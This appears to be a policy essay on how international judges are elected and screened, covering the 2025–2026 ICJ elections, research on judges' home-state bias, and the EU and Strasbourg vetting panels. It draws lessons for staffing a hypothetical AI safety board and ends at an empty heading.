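Jalloh reached the required eight votes in the Council's second round, and Okowa passed the required 97 in the Assembly's third. Elias then withdrew, and both organs voted again. In the Assembly, Jalloh gained 18 votes and Okowa only two, so most of Elias's supporters seem to have preferred Jalloh, but Okowa already had a majority. In the Council, Okowa gained two votes. Only one member there had backed Elias, so at least one of those votes must have come from a member that had just voted for Jalloh.

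One government changing its vote was therefore enough to settle the seat. Jalloh would have needed 36 more votes in the Assembly than he received in its third round for the two organs to agree on him instead. The Statute gives the two majorities equal weight, but far fewer governments have to change their votes to shift the Council's. This may help explain why the Assembly's choice won in 2025, as it had in 2017. If an AI authority required a similar double vote, one by all member states and one by a small council of AI powers, the larger body might usually prevail, and the AI powers would surely notice this before they signed.

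### November 2026: Britain returns and Latin America loses a seat

Five full terms were up for election on 3 November 2026. Okowa and Jordan's Mahmoud Hmoud, who had both joined the Court in 2025 to fill vacancies, stood again. The judges from Brazil, France and India did not, according to WAM's Arabic-language report *انتخاب خمسة قضاة لعضوية محكمة العدل الدولية*. Nigeria's Elias, one of ten candidates, withdrew before the vote.

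Four of the remaining nine won both majorities in the first round: Hmoud, Dapo Akande of Britain, François Alabrune of France and Rena Lee of Singapore. Lee had 151 of 191 votes in the Assembly and 13 of 15 in the Council, according to The Straits Times' *Rena Lee becomes first S’porean elected as International Court of Justice judge*.

The fifth seat took longer to fill. Ecuador's Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez had a majority in the Council but fell short in the Assembly and later withdrew (Anadolu, *UN elects 5 judges to International Court of Justice for 9-year terms*, 2026). The candidates from Sierra Leone and South Korea also withdrew, leaving Kenya's Phoebe Okowa against Peru's Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza in the third round (尚, *联合国新选出5名国际法院法官*, Xinhua, 2026). Okowa won with 183 votes in the Assembly and 13 in the Council (Africanews, *Kenya’s Phoebe Okowa elected to International Court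 of Justice*, 2026).

The result changes the regional balance from 6 February 2027. The table assumes that the ten judges whose seats were not up for election stay, and counts the American judge with the Western group.

| Regional group | Customary share | Until 5 February 2027 | From 6 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Asia-Pacific | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 3 |
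| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Britain's return brought the Western group back to its usual five seats, but Asia kept the extra seat it won in 2017. As a result, Latin America lost a seat and now has only the Mexican judge. If Vázquez-Bermúdez had beaten Okowa, Africa would have lost a seat instead. Four of the five permanent members will have a judge, up from three.

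Okowa won 183 votes in the last round, so at most ten states can have voted for Ibáñez Carranza, although the Latin American and Caribbean group has 33 members and she was its last chance to keep a second judge. This does not fit well with the Straits Times' suggestion before the vote that regional blocs would back their own candidates to protect their shares. Perhaps the group had accepted defeat once Ecuador's candidate withdrew. The group held its second seat by custom, with no rule to guarantee it, and lost it when enough states preferred another candidate.

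A safety authority that relied on custom for its balance would face the same risk. With nine seats instead of 15, one upset could leave a region without a member. States could prevent that by writing regional seats into the treaty, but they would lose the freedom to reject a region's weak candidates.

### What wins an election

The five winners in 2026 are accomplished international lawyers. Akande is a professor at Oxford and Okowa at Queen Mary University of London, and both have argued cases before the Court. The other three spent much of their careers working for governments. According to Ynet, Alabrune was legal adviser to the French foreign ministry and is now ambassador to the Netherlands. Hmoud held the equivalent post in Jordan's foreign ministry and later became Jordan's ambassador to the UN. Lee worked in Singapore's Attorney-General's Chambers and chaired the UN negotiations that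 produced a treaty on marine life in the high seas.

None of these careers, as Ynet describes them, includes time as a judge in a national court. Two of the losing candidates had long experience as international judges, Ibáñez Carranza at the International Criminal Court and South Korea's Jin-Hyun Paik at the tribunal for the law of the sea, but that was clearly not enough to win them seats. They may also have lost for other reasons, as Paik was competing in a region that already had more than its share of seats, and the United States had imposed sanctions on Ibáñez Carranza over her work at the criminal court.

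Being well known to diplomats probably helps more. Akande, Hmoud and Okowa have all served on the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts elected by the General Assembly, so each had already won an election among much the same voters. The nomination counts also suggest that diplomatic ties help, since collecting nominations from dozens of national groups takes help from embassies as well as legal standing. The four candidates with the most nominations, Akande (43), Alabrune (40), Lee (33) and Okowa (26), all won, although Hmoud won with 15 while Paik lost with 21.

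Britain campaigned openly for Akande's election. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK judge takes on key role in upholding international law* (2026) credits a campaign backed by the prime minister, other ministers and diplomats across the world. In *Congratulations to Dapo (Final Instalment)* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic wrote of "years of effort and campaigning" by the ministry and the candidate. The prime minister said he was proud that Akande was "representing the UK", but under the Statute Akande will not represent the UK, and he pledged to serve independently.

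Governments also trade votes, with one promising to support another's candidate for the Court in return for support in a different UN election. Because the ballot is secret, nobody knows how many votes are traded, and a government can break its promise unnoticed. Trading helps countries that have many diplomats and many other elections in which to offer support. It weakens the link between a candidate's merit and the number of votes they receive, although a government can still use trades to elect an excellent candidate. Novosad and Werker found that investment in diplomacy predicts which countries get senior UN posts, and this probably applies to the Court too.

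Britain's choice of Akande is somewhat reassuring, because a government that wanted an obedient judge would be unlikely to choose him. Britain campaigned for him even though he had reportedly supported Mauritius in its case against Britain over the Chagos Islands, according to Woolley in *UK judge elected to the International Court of Justice*.

The same kind of election would probably do worse at choosing AI experts. Many of the diplomats who handle legal matters at the UN are lawyers, and some will have negotiated with the candidates for the Court or read their work. But few could tell a first-rate evaluator of AI models from a mediocre one. They would likely rely on what they can judge, such as experience in AI diplomacy, and a board of skilled negotiators could be poorly equipped to assess whether a training run is dangerous.

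### Israel's objection to the new judges

Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, called the winners' résumés "troubling", Ynet reports. Hmoud had argued for Jordan in the Court's 2004 and 2024 advisory proceedings on the West Bank. Okowa acted for Namibia in the 2024 proceedings, and Akande advised Japan. Danon asked whether such people could be impartial in South Africa's genocide case against Israel, which is still before the Court.

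His complaint covers two kinds of conduct. Okowa and Akande were counsel, and a lawyer who argues a client's case does not necessarily believe it. Excluding everyone who has acted for a state would also rule out much of the expertise that Article 2 requires. Russia could make the same objection to Alabrune, who represented France in proceedings that Ukraine brought against Russia.

The objection to Hmoud is stronger because he had spoken about the same war as the pending case. On 30 October 2023, as Jordan's ambassador, he told the Security Council that Israel was committing "ethnic cleansing" and "war crimes". Danon said that a judge had accused Israel of genocide, which goes further than the words Ynet quotes.

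Article 17 would not clearly require Hmoud to withdraw, because South Africa's case is separate from the advisory proceedings in which he appeared. The Court has also been reluctant to exclude former diplomats. In January 2004 Israel objected to Judge Nabil Elaraby, who had dealt with the conflict for Egypt and had given a newspaper interview about it. The Court kept him on the case by 13 votes to one. It reasoned that he had acted as a representative of his country, and that the interview did not address the question before the judges. The dissenting judge, Thomas Buergenthal, thought the interview was enough to create an appearance of bias.

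The majority's distinction protects a judge who stated a government's position, even though outsiders can't tell whether he also believed it. Buergenthal's test is easier for a distrustful state to accept, but it would exclude more people and encourage states to search old speeches for grounds to object.

An AI authority would face this problem constantly, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, advised a government on AI or said in public how dangerous they think the technology is. A rule could exclude members from decisions about a former employer or client for a fixed number of years, without treating a general opinion about AI risk as bias. But a member who has publicly said that a particular training run should or should not go ahead should not vote on that run.

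## How international judges vote when their own state is a party

ICJ judges may hear cases to which their own country is a party, and they usually vote for it. This doesn't prove bias, because the country may have had the better case. Researchers have no list of correct judgments to check the votes against, so they compare the judge with colleagues who considered the same arguments and evidence.

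### Separating bias from being right

Suppose a court hears complaints against governments, some against State A and many more against other states. The figures in this table are invented.

| Share of votes for the government | Cases against State A | Cases against other states |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from State A | 80% | 65% |
| Colleagues in the same cases | 55% | 50% |

Home-state bias is a member's tendency to favour his or her own country more than colleagues do on the same question. A first estimate for this judge is 80 − 55, or 25 percentage points. But the judge is also more lenient than colleagues towards other governments, by 15 points. Subtracting that general leniency leaves

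(80 − 55) − (65 − 50) = 10 points.

Even the 10 points may not all be bias, because a judge from State A may understand its law better than colleagues do and be right where they are wrong. The estimate can also be too low. If the judge persuades colleagues to be lenient towards State A, their votes move closer to the judge's and the gap shrinks, although the harm is greater. A court that prefers unanimous decisions will also leave few recorded disagreements to measure.

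### Votes for the home state

In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) tested whether judges' ties to one of the parties predicted their votes in disputes between states. They found that judges voted for their home states about 90% of the time.

Because of judges ad hoc, each side usually has a judge, which makes that figure easier to interpret. If a dispute has one winner, two impartial judges who both read the law correctly will vote the same way, so between them they will support their own states half the time. For the rate to reach 90%, both judges in at least eight of every ten pairs must have voted for their own states. Real judgments often give each side something, which makes this calculation less exact, but the gap is too large for good legal arguments to explain. The gap also persisted in the cases the Court decided between 2005 and 2016.

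The European Court of Human Rights is a closer parallel to a safety authority. It hears complaints against European governments, mostly from private individuals, and the judge elected for the accused state normally sits on the case. No judge from an opposing state balances that vote. Erik Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, used a dataset of the court's dissents to look for several kinds of bias. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government, but none that judges systematically favoured states culturally close to their own or politically allied with it.

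Judges from formerly socialist countries, by contrast, were more likely than their colleagues to find violations by their own governments and by other formerly socialist governments. Shikhelman (2023), in a draft of *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds in the United Nations Human Rights Committee*, cites a similar finding from a study of the International Criminal Court. The court was more likely to rule against the defendants, who were all African, when more African judges sat on the panel. The data were very limited, so this is at most a hint. Still, members who know a government well may be harder on it than outsiders, and excluding all nationals on the assumption that they will favor their own state will sometimes remove its strongest critics.

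It is not certain why home bias is so much more evident at the ICJ. States bring it disputes over borders, the use of force and other matters where a government may care a great deal about a single judge's vote. A typical human rights complaint matters less to the government concerned. If that is the reason, a safety authority should expect home bias closer to the ICJ's whenever it considers stopping a national flagship project.

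### Votes for states that resemble the judge's own

Posner and de Figueiredo found that ICJ judges favoured their own states and also states about as wealthy as their own. The evidence that they favoured similar political regimes was weaker, and the evidence on shared language and religion weaker still. There was little or no evidence that they favoured states in the same regional or military alliances. Bias towards a member's own state is fairly easy to deal with, because the member can withdraw from cases about that country, but this would not remove bias towards similar states.

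Dyevre (2025) found that ICJ judges divided along much the same line as their home countries, from pro-Western to anti-Western. He used the court's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place the judges on a scale, with those who often voted together close to one another. He then compared their positions with estimates for their home countries based on votes in the UN General Assembly. A country's Assembly record also helped to predict which other judges its own judge would side with, and how closely judges would align with the parties before them.

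The two studies measure different things, which may explain most of their disagreement. Two countries can vote together in the Assembly for decades without a military alliance, so a test based on treaties would miss what they have in common. Dyevre also leaves out unanimous decisions, so his results describe only how judges vote when they disagree. Applying them to all the Court's decisions would exaggerate the role of politics.

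The 18 members of the UN Human Rights Committee monitor a treaty on civil and political rights and rule on complaints from individuals. They serve in a personal capacity, but only their own state can nominate them, and they need a new nomination every four years. By the Committee's practice, they take no part in complaints against the state that nominated them. Researchers can therefore use their votes to look for bias that remains after nationals withdraw, but not to measure home-state bias directly.

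Shikhelman coded all 571 decisions on the merits that the Committee issued between 1997 and 2013, a total of 8,317 individual votes. Members found no violation in only 16% of those votes. In the published article, Shikhelman (2025) asks whether members from countries with a good record on a particular right vote differently when that right is at stake. In general, she found no strong evidence that they do. The clearest exception was in immigration and asylum cases, where members from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, were more likely to side with governments. They were also somewhat more likely to do so overall.

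One example is a complaint against Canada by a Christian priest from Pakistan whom Canada wanted to deport. The majority found that deportation would violate his rights. Seven members, six of them from OECD countries, dissented on the ground that he had not shown the Canadian procedure to be arbitrary or irregular. They were not protecting Canada as such, but a strict ruling against it would have constrained every rich country that turns away asylum seekers, including the dissenters' own. A lawyer from such a country might also have more confidence in procedures like Canada's.

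Shikhelman's earlier *Diversity and Decision-Making* (2017) suggests that the finding should not be overstated. She describes Western members' support for states from their own region in immigration cases as the most significant pattern in the data. On most other issues, she found no significant influence from members' backgrounds.

The asylum cases show a gap in any rule that requires members of an AI authority to withdraw only when their own country's developer is under review. Suppose the board has to decide how much evidence a Chinese developer must supply before a run. An American member has no stake in that run, but will know that American developers must meet the same standard next month. National rivalry might lead the member to favour a strict standard, while concern for American developers might lead them to favour a lenient one, and the historical cases do not show which motive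 would be stronger.

### Why judges lean towards home

Three things could lead judges to vote for their home state more often. Governments may choose people who already share their outlook. Judges may find arguments from their own legal culture more convincing. Or they may worry about reappointment and later jobs. Since all three would produce extra votes for the home state, we cannot tell them apart from the overall rate of such votes. But each should also lead to bias in different kinds of other cases.

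If governments select like-minded people, a judge's lean should be visible from the first case, extend to cases about other countries, and not grow as the end of a term approaches. Voeten tested part of this in a 2007 article, *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*. He used dissents at the European Court of Human Rights to place judges on a scale from restrained to activist, with activists more willing to extend the court's reach over governments. Governments that favoured European integration, or that hoped to join the European Union, had appointed more activist judges. This offers a second possible explanation for why judges from formerly socialist countries were strict. Many of their governments were applying for membership at the time and had reason to send judges who would look independent.

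If legal culture influences judges' votes, judges should favour states with a legal tradition similar to their own, even states their government dislikes. The evidence for this is patchy. ICJ judges seem to favour states that share a majority language with their own. But in his 2007 article on the European Court of Human Rights, Voeten could not explain differences in judges' activism by legal culture or by their countries' human rights records. N. L. Arold's qualitative research at the European court, which Shikhelman also reviews, suggests that judges from formerly socialist countries understood human rights somewhat differently. These findings are compatible, since judges may think differently about human rights and still vote the same way in most cases.

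Career pressure should affect votes mainly in cases against the judge's own government, and mainly among judges who still need something from it. Voeten's finding about insecure careers fits this prediction but fits the other two explanations poorly, since secure and insecure judges from the same country share a legal culture and often the same appointing government. But governments may choose different sorts of people for insecure posts, which could also explain the finding. Øyvind Stiansen has since used the European court's change to non-renewable terms as a stronger test of career pressure.

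Being chosen by one side may also be enough to create some loyalty to it. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, tested this with an experiment on professional arbitrators, the private judges whom parties to a dispute appoint. They gave the arbitrators a hypothetical dispute and varied at random which party had appointed them. The arbitrators leaned towards the side that had appointed them. Because the appointments were random, the arbitrators' earlier opinions and legal culture cannot explain the difference. A hypothetical dispute is a mild test, and real appointments could have a larger or smaller effect.

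The evidence from the ICJ does not separate these explanations well, though selection probably accounts for much of the support that judges ad hoc give to the states that chose them. The distinction matters for a safety authority because limiting members to a single term would reduce career pressure but not the effect of selection. If appointment itself creates loyalty, the home government should not appoint the member, even if it may suggest names.

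Judges can also be partial for reasons unrelated to their home state. In January 2024 the ICJ ordered six provisional measures in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. Israel's judge ad hoc, Aharon Barak, voted for two of them, while Julia Sebutinde, the Court's Ugandan judge, voted against all six. Verfassungsblog's *From One ICJ to Another* (2025) recounts a speech at a church in Uganda in August 2025 in which Sebutinde reportedly said that "the Lord is counting on me to stand on the side of Israel" and counted her own country among those against Israel. A recusal rule based on nationality would have removed Barak, who voted against the state that chose him on two measures, and kept Sebutinde.

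### How often one vote changes the result

A biased vote does not directly change the result if enough other judges vote the other way. At the ICJ, the two national judges' votes often cancel out, even when the bench is evenly divided. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Court's predecessor had to decide whether Turkey could prosecute a French officer after a collision at sea. The judges split six to six, and the president used his casting vote in Turkey's favour. The French and Turkish judges had each voted for their own country, so without them the vote would have been five to five, with the same result. But France would have won six to five if Turkey had not been allowed to add a judge.

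The same thing happened in 1966, when Ethiopia and Liberia challenged South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia. Each side's chosen judge voted for that side, the judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case for South Africa. In both cases, the outcome could have been different if only one side had had a national judge.

Shikhelman concluded in *Geopolitics and Culture in the United Nations Human Rights Committee* that individual members' voting patterns usually did not affect the Committee's final decisions, which should generally be regarded as unbiased. That is reassuring, but it may not apply to a nine-member board. The Committee is twice that size, its members agree most of the time, and governments have less reason to put pressure on them because many refuse to treat the Committee's rulings as binding. By one count, governments had fully implemented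 only about 12% of those rulings by 2011.

On a nine-member board, a single vote decides the matter when the other eight split four to four. Assume that a training run is dangerous, that each of those eight votes to stop it with probability q, and that they judge independently. The chance of an even split is

70 × q⁴ × (1 − q)⁴,

where 70 is the number of ways to choose four members out of eight. If the danger is obvious and q is 90%, the chance is about 0.5%. At 70% it is about 14%, and when the eight are no better than a coin toss it is 27%.

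Suppose eight of the nine members each recognise a dangerous run 70% of the time, and the ninth always votes to let home developers proceed. The board then lets through about 19% of the dangerous runs from the ninth member's country, compared with about 10% if the ninth judged like the others. A member from a rival state might offset this by voting to stop every run, but that would also block safe ones. The ICJ can balance national votes because the two states have opposing claims. A safety authority would be weighing one state's project against a danger to everyone, and no country's judge ad hoc would naturally represent all the people at risk.

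### What a national can explain to colleagues

The traditional defence of the national judge is that someone on the bench should understand the law and language of the country whose conduct is in question. A foreign judge can read a translated statute and still not know how the country's courts apply it or which official makes the decision in practice.

Judges' regional knowledge appears to have made a real difference at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, and they did not use it to defend their governments. In the 1970s and 1980s, many Latin American governments abducted opponents and denied holding them. The victims' families could rarely prove who was responsible, and no treaty article at the time prohibited disappearances as such. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the court held that if a state had carried out or tolerated a systematic pattern of disappearances and then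 failed to investigate, judges could find it responsible for violating rights such as the right to life. Some scholars argue, in Shikhelman's account, that the judges were ready to develop this approach because they came from the region and knew how widespread disappearances were and what a missing record was likely to mean.

Local knowledge would be similarly useful on an AI board. A Chinese member might see at once that a developer's safety report follows a ministry's required form and omits anything the form does not require. An American member might know which of a laboratory's promises its lawyers consider enforceable. But the other members need these explanations more than they need the national's vote, and a national without a vote could give them at a hearing, where others could question them.

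Some scholars would go further and let judges act more directly for their states. Posner and John Yoo have argued that states are more willing to use international tribunals, and to comply with them, when the judges are closer to their governments. Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied that independence gives such courts their legitimacy and effect. The voting data cannot settle this because they measure judges' bias, not whether states comply. A board of national advocates might win more compliance with its stop orders, but the arithmetic above suggests that it would issue fewer against developers from its members' own states.

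### Measuring the same bias in technical decisions

Technical bodies have already borrowed from courts on conflicts of interest. In 2010 the compliance committee of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries, had before it UNFCCC's *Summary of relevant case law on conflict of interest* (2010), which drew mainly on the International Court of Justice and also on human rights bodies. The summary shows that a body dealing with emissions data expected the same conflicts of interest as a court, but it does not measure whether the committee's members were biased.

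Technical work may be less biased, because members can rerun a test and an engineer who misreads a result in a laboratory's favour risks an embarrassing correction from colleagues. But central bankers also work with numbers, and economists have looked for home bias in their votes. National interest can also affect how members weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of a needless stop, even if everyone reads the test results correctly.

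An AI authority could identify the source of national bias more precisely than researchers can in courts. Before each vote, every member could write down the probability that the run is dangerous. If members from the developer's country repeatedly gave lower probabilities than their colleagues, the bias would lie in how they read the evidence. If their probabilities matched but they still voted to proceed more often, they would be more willing to accept danger to avoid stopping a run. Better testing could help with the first kind of bias but would do little about the second.

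The authority would be slow to detect whether a member favours developers from their own country, because few developers train frontier models. If colleagues would support a training run about half the time, the standard error of one member's approval rate over n cases is about 0.5/√n. To distinguish a 10-point bias from chance with 95% confidence, the authority would need roughly 100 cases from that member's country, which would take more than eight years at one a month. Pooling several members from the same country would help only a little, since they would be voting on the same runs.

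Calculating home-state bias requires a record of how each member voted, but a government that sees this record can reward or punish its national. The authority could show the votes to an outside auditor immediately and publish them only after the members concerned have left office.

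## Expert panels that screen nominees to the European courts

Since 2010, separate panels of independent experts have assessed candidates for the European Union's courts in Luxembourg and for the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. No independent expert assesses candidates for the International Court of Justice before states elect them. The European panels' opinions are not binding, but EU governments have followed every negative one, while several governments have ignored a negative opinion from the Strasbourg panel.

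### The Article 255 panel

The EU's higher court, the Court of Justice, has one judge from each of the 27 member states. It also has 11 advocates-general, who write independent advice on its cases. The General Court below it has two judges from each state. These allocations fix the nationality balance before anyone considers merit, so the panel only has to decide whether each country's nominee is good enough.

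Before 2010, each government named one candidate and the other governments almost always agreed. In *Looking Ahead* (2025), Allan Rosas recalls his surprise in 2001 that nobody held an open competition or vetted him before he became a judge at the Court of Justice. The Treaty of Lisbon then created the panel through Article 255 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

The panel has seven members, who are former members of the two courts, judges of national supreme courts or other lawyers of recognised competence. The EU's member governments appoint them through the Council of the European Union, on a proposal from the president of the Court of Justice. The European Parliament proposes one of the seven. Members serve four years, can serve a second term, and receive only their expenses. *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2644* (2025), which appointed the present members from March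 2026, refers to a balance of regions and legal systems, so geography also matters in choosing the panel. Parliament chose Maria Berger of Austria by 441 votes to 170, according to its *Appointment of Maria Berger to the panel set up under Article 255*.

A government proposes one person and explains its choice. The candidate sends a CV, a letter, up to three publications and written accounts of one to three complex cases. Candidates for a first term then have a private one-hour hearing with the Article 255 panel, in which they speak for ten minutes and answer questions for fifty. The panel's *Seventh Activity Report* (2022) explains that the questions mainly test reasoning. The panel does not penalize candidates for failing to answer a question outside their field, and it welcomes unusual opinions if they can defend them. It assesses legal ability, experience, independence and integrity,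 languages, and aptitude for working in an international setting. The panel gives its opinion on the day of the hearing, but the whole process took 82 days on average between 2020 and early 2022.

The treaty requires judges of the Court of Justice to be independent beyond doubt, and either to qualify for their country's highest judicial office or to be jurists of recognised competence. Some critics therefore think the panel should automatically pass any sitting supreme court judge. Rosas, then the panel's president, replied that it had assessed every candidate's suitability since 2010, as the treaty's drafters seem to have intended. The critics' reading would also let a government that controls appointments to its own supreme court decide who qualifies for the Court of Justice.

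### Why governments follow opinions that do not bind them

The Article 255 panel had rejected 36 of 163 nominees for a first term, or 22%, by 28 February 2026, according to its *Committee 255 Work*. It had rejected none of the 150 people whom governments proposed for another term.

Every government that received a negative opinion withdrew its nominee and later proposed someone else. The governments appoint by common accord, so a single refusal can stop an appointment. For this reason, Jonathan Mance, a former British supreme court judge who joined the panel when it began work in 2010, calls a negative opinion "inevitably fatal" (*Introductory Talk*, 2025). He says one government contested a rejection, but no other government supported it.

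But unanimity cannot be the whole explanation, because governments could already veto each other's nominees before 2010 and hardly ever did. A government that objected to a neighbour's candidate probably expected the neighbour to object to its own. The panel gives governments grounds for refusal that do not come from a rival. A government also loses fairly little by accepting a rejection, since the country keeps its seat and can nominate again. On a nine-member AI board with no guaranteed seats, a country could lose its place after a rejection, so its government would have much more reason to fight the panel's opinion. An AI authority could avoid this by letting the same country or regional group nominate someone else.

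The panel rejected none of the 35 nominees who sought another term between 2010 and 2013, which is harder to explain. Terms last six years, so most of these judges must have first taken office before the panel existed. If they had failed as often as new nominees do, the panel would have rejected about eight. Governments may have quietly dropped their weakest judges, and the others had learned the work. But the panel also examines renewals less closely. It normally assesses them on paper, and says it would reject a sitting judge only in exceptional cases. Since 2021 it has compared how long each judge's cases took with the court's internal deadlines, which might identify a slow judge but reveals little about bias.

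The panel also cannot protect a good judge whose government wants someone else. In one case, a government proposed replacing a judge who had been filling a vacancy for only about five months. The panel warned the member states that not reappointing judges in this position could undermine judicial independence. It had no power to keep the judge in office, but the new candidate withdrew and the judge stayed.

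### Strasbourg's panel and the Assembly vote

The European Court of Human Rights belongs to the Council of Europe, a larger organisation separate from the EU. It too has one judge per member state, but each government must submit three candidates. Seven experts, whom the governments appoint through the organisation's Committee of Ministers, assess the list in confidence. The list then goes to the Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments. A committee of the Assembly interviews each candidate for 30 minutes and recommends whether to accept the list. The Assembly then elects one of the three, who needs an absolute majority in the first round or the most votes in the second.

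The Advisory Panel has seven experts, five of whom must agree before it adopts an opinion. They may not interview candidates, so they rely on CVs, answers from governments and public information. This makes it very hard for them to judge character, and they normally have to presume it is good. Mance found the EU panel's interviews valuable, and says a few produced direct evidence of how far the panel could rely on a candidate's integrity.

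In the three years to June 2025, the Advisory Panel found 12 of 73 candidates unqualified (16%), according to the Council of Europe's *Sixth activity report for the attention of the Committee of Ministers* (2025). In the preceding three years it rejected 15 of 54 (28%). The drop may not mean that nominees have improved, because the numbers are small and one bad list can account for three rejections. The report also notes that governments have been proposing younger candidates for some years, often with less experience.

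Four governments sent lists to the Assembly without replacing the candidates whom the Advisory Panel had found unqualified, and the Assembly rejected all four lists. In an earlier period ending in November 2022, three governments had done the same, and the Assembly rejected two of their lists and accepted the third. The Panel's opinion therefore matters mainly because the Assembly usually enforces it. But Assembly members can be lobbied, and they may disagree with the experts. One government, for example, excluded experienced people by barring dual nationals from applying. The Panel warned about this, but the Assembly went ahead with the election.

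A government whose list is rejected does not always submit a better one. Anca Ailincai, a law professor whose figures Mance quotes, counted 77 lists over about a decade, of which 26 did not lead to an election. The Assembly formally rejected 18 of the 26, 15 on substantive grounds. It rejected Poland's lists in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and two lists each from Azerbaijan, Albania, Slovakia and Türkiye. When a list fails, the previous judge may stay on or the seat may stay empty. An AI authority could not wait through repeated rejections for a member, so it would need a deadline after which someone other than the government fills the seat.

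### Secret opinions

The EU panel sends its opinions only to the member governments. It argues that publication would invade candidates' privacy and make its deliberations less frank, and the European Ombudsman has accepted this. Confidentiality probably also helps recruitment, since a supreme court judge might not apply if the whole profession could read the panel's reasons for an unfavourable opinion.

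A law professor objected in a request for access to documents, *Opinions of the 255 Committee on the suitability of the candidates*, that some candidates had failed for having too few years of experience, although the treaty sets no minimum. The professor added that publishing all the opinions would remove doubts about the panel's impartiality. Rosas replies that the panel's activity reports already explain its criteria. These reports help governments choose better nominees, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the panel applied the same standard to a French nominee as to a Maltese one.

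Secrecy also protects candidates less than it appears to. In a reply to another request, the Council of the European Union (2025) listed letters in which Portugal proposed one candidate for judge at the Court of Justice in July 2024 and another in December. Anyone who knew both names could have guessed that the panel had rejected the first candidate, even if there was another reason for the change.

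At the request of the Committee of Ministers, the Advisory Panel now publishes its comments on how governments choose candidates, but does not name the countries. It had concerns about the selection procedure for at least 15 of 35 lists of candidates. In one country, interviewers asked applicants about past political demonstrations. In another, almost everyone on the selection body was a minister or a senior official. Leaving out country names would work less well for an AI authority with nine seats, because readers could easily identify the nominee. The authority could instead let an outside auditor read every opinion and report whether the panel had been consistent.

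### Screeners who prefer people like themselves

When judges help to choose judges, they may favour candidates with careers like their own. Some critics claim that the EU panel is trying to build an "EU law bureaucracy", a narrow group of specialists in Union law. Rosas replies that the judges in Luxembourg have very different backgrounds and that national judges or former judges have always made up most of the panel. The second point answers the complaint that former EU judges run the panel, but a panel of national judges might still undervalue a practising lawyer or an academic.

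A better defence is that the panel can reject candidates but cannot propose its own. In Strasbourg, judges have even less influence over who joins them. *Judicial Self-Government and the Sui Generis Case of the European Court* describes their role in selection as at best "embryonic". Rejections could still narrow the range of backgrounds on a court over time if they fell mainly on candidates from one kind of career. Testing this would mean comparing the backgrounds of accepted and rejected candidates. The Advisory Panel publishes the backgrounds of everyone it assesses (41% judges, 26% professors, 11% practising lawyers and 22% others) but does not break down its rejections in the same way.

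The danger that screeners will favour people like themselves is greater for an AI authority. If most of them had worked at the same few laboratories, they might reject a nuclear safety engineer for knowing too little about training runs. The board would then consist of people likely to make the same mistakes. To prevent this, bodies such as science academies, aviation and nuclear regulators, and national AI institutes could each appoint some of the screeners, with no more than two from any one field.

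Governments could also put pressure on the screeners. In both European systems, screeners may be reappointed once by the governments whose nominees they assess. In July 2026, governments reappointed three members of the Strasbourg panel, according to the Council of Europe's *Advisory Panel of Experts on Candidates for Election as Judge* (2026). The pressure is probably weak, since the work is unpaid and most members have already had distinguished careers. Limiting screeners to one term would remove it and have few drawbacks.

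Screeners can also have ties to a nominee's country. Members of the Advisory Panel must withdraw when it considers a list from their own country, but their colleagues may ask them to explain a national qualification or procedure. An AI authority could use the same rule, which would let its panel draw on members' knowledge of their own countries without letting them vote on those countries' nominees.

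### A minimum standard and the search for the best

The EU panel considers one candidate at a time. It cannot ask whether the country has someone better, and Mance points out that if the panel rejects a nominee, the next may be just as bad or worse. It also cannot correct a shortage of some kind of expertise on the court. The Advisory Panel sees three names but, like the EU panel, applies only a minimum standard. It cannot know why seemingly excellent people are missing from a list, which it calls a "blind spot".

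Suppose possible nominees are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and a government nominates at random, so the average appointee scores 50. If a panel rejects the bottom 22%, roughly the EU's rejection rate, the average rises to 61. Choosing the best of three random candidates without a minimum standard gives an average of 75, and doing both gives just over 80. But the gain from having three candidates disappears if a government lists its favourite beside two clearly worse people, which is why Strasbourg's rule that all three must be qualified matters.

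Panels may also raise standards before anyone is nominated. The EU panel asks governments how they chose their candidate, and a sound national procedure can count in a borderline candidate's favour. By 2022, 17 member states routinely advertised the posts. The Advisory Panel believes that nominees have improved over its 15 years, partly because governments know that it will check them. This is plausible, but it is judging its own effect. The EU panel's rejection rate for first-term candidates has stayed at around 20 to 25%, so weak nominations have not become noticeably rarer, unless the panel has become stricter.

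When EU governments decided to enlarge the General Court, it did not need twice as many judges, so some countries would have had to go without a second one. According to Mance, the panel might have helped to choose between candidates. Smaller states feared that their candidates would lose, so the governments paid for more judges than the court needed and gave every country a second one. A board with nine seats could not avoid a competition on merit in this way.

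The Caribbean Court of Justice gives governments a much smaller role than either European system does. An independent commission of 11 members advertises the posts, interviews applicants and appoints the judges by majority vote, without nominations from governments. The court's president chairs the commission, and the other members include lawyers, legal academics, representatives of civil society and the heads of national service commissions. Governments appoint only the president, which requires a three-quarters majority and the commission's recommendation. No country has a reserved seat, and the commission has appointed judges from England and the Netherlands.

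This commission can look for the best applicant and for skills that the court lacks. It also removes the influence that governments have through choosing nominees. But the court's president chairs it, so the worry that judges will choose people like themselves applies more strongly than in Europe. Several Caribbean countries still send final appeals to the Privy Council in London. This is only weak evidence against the commission, because leaving usually requires a constitutional amendment, and voters in Grenada and in Antigua and Barbuda rejected one.

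A commission of this kind would suit the posts on an AI board that need safety engineering or good judgment, which candidates from many countries could fill. It would be harder to get the leading AI states to accept it for every seat, because they would give up the right to nominate and any assurance of having a national on the board.

### Making a negative opinion stick

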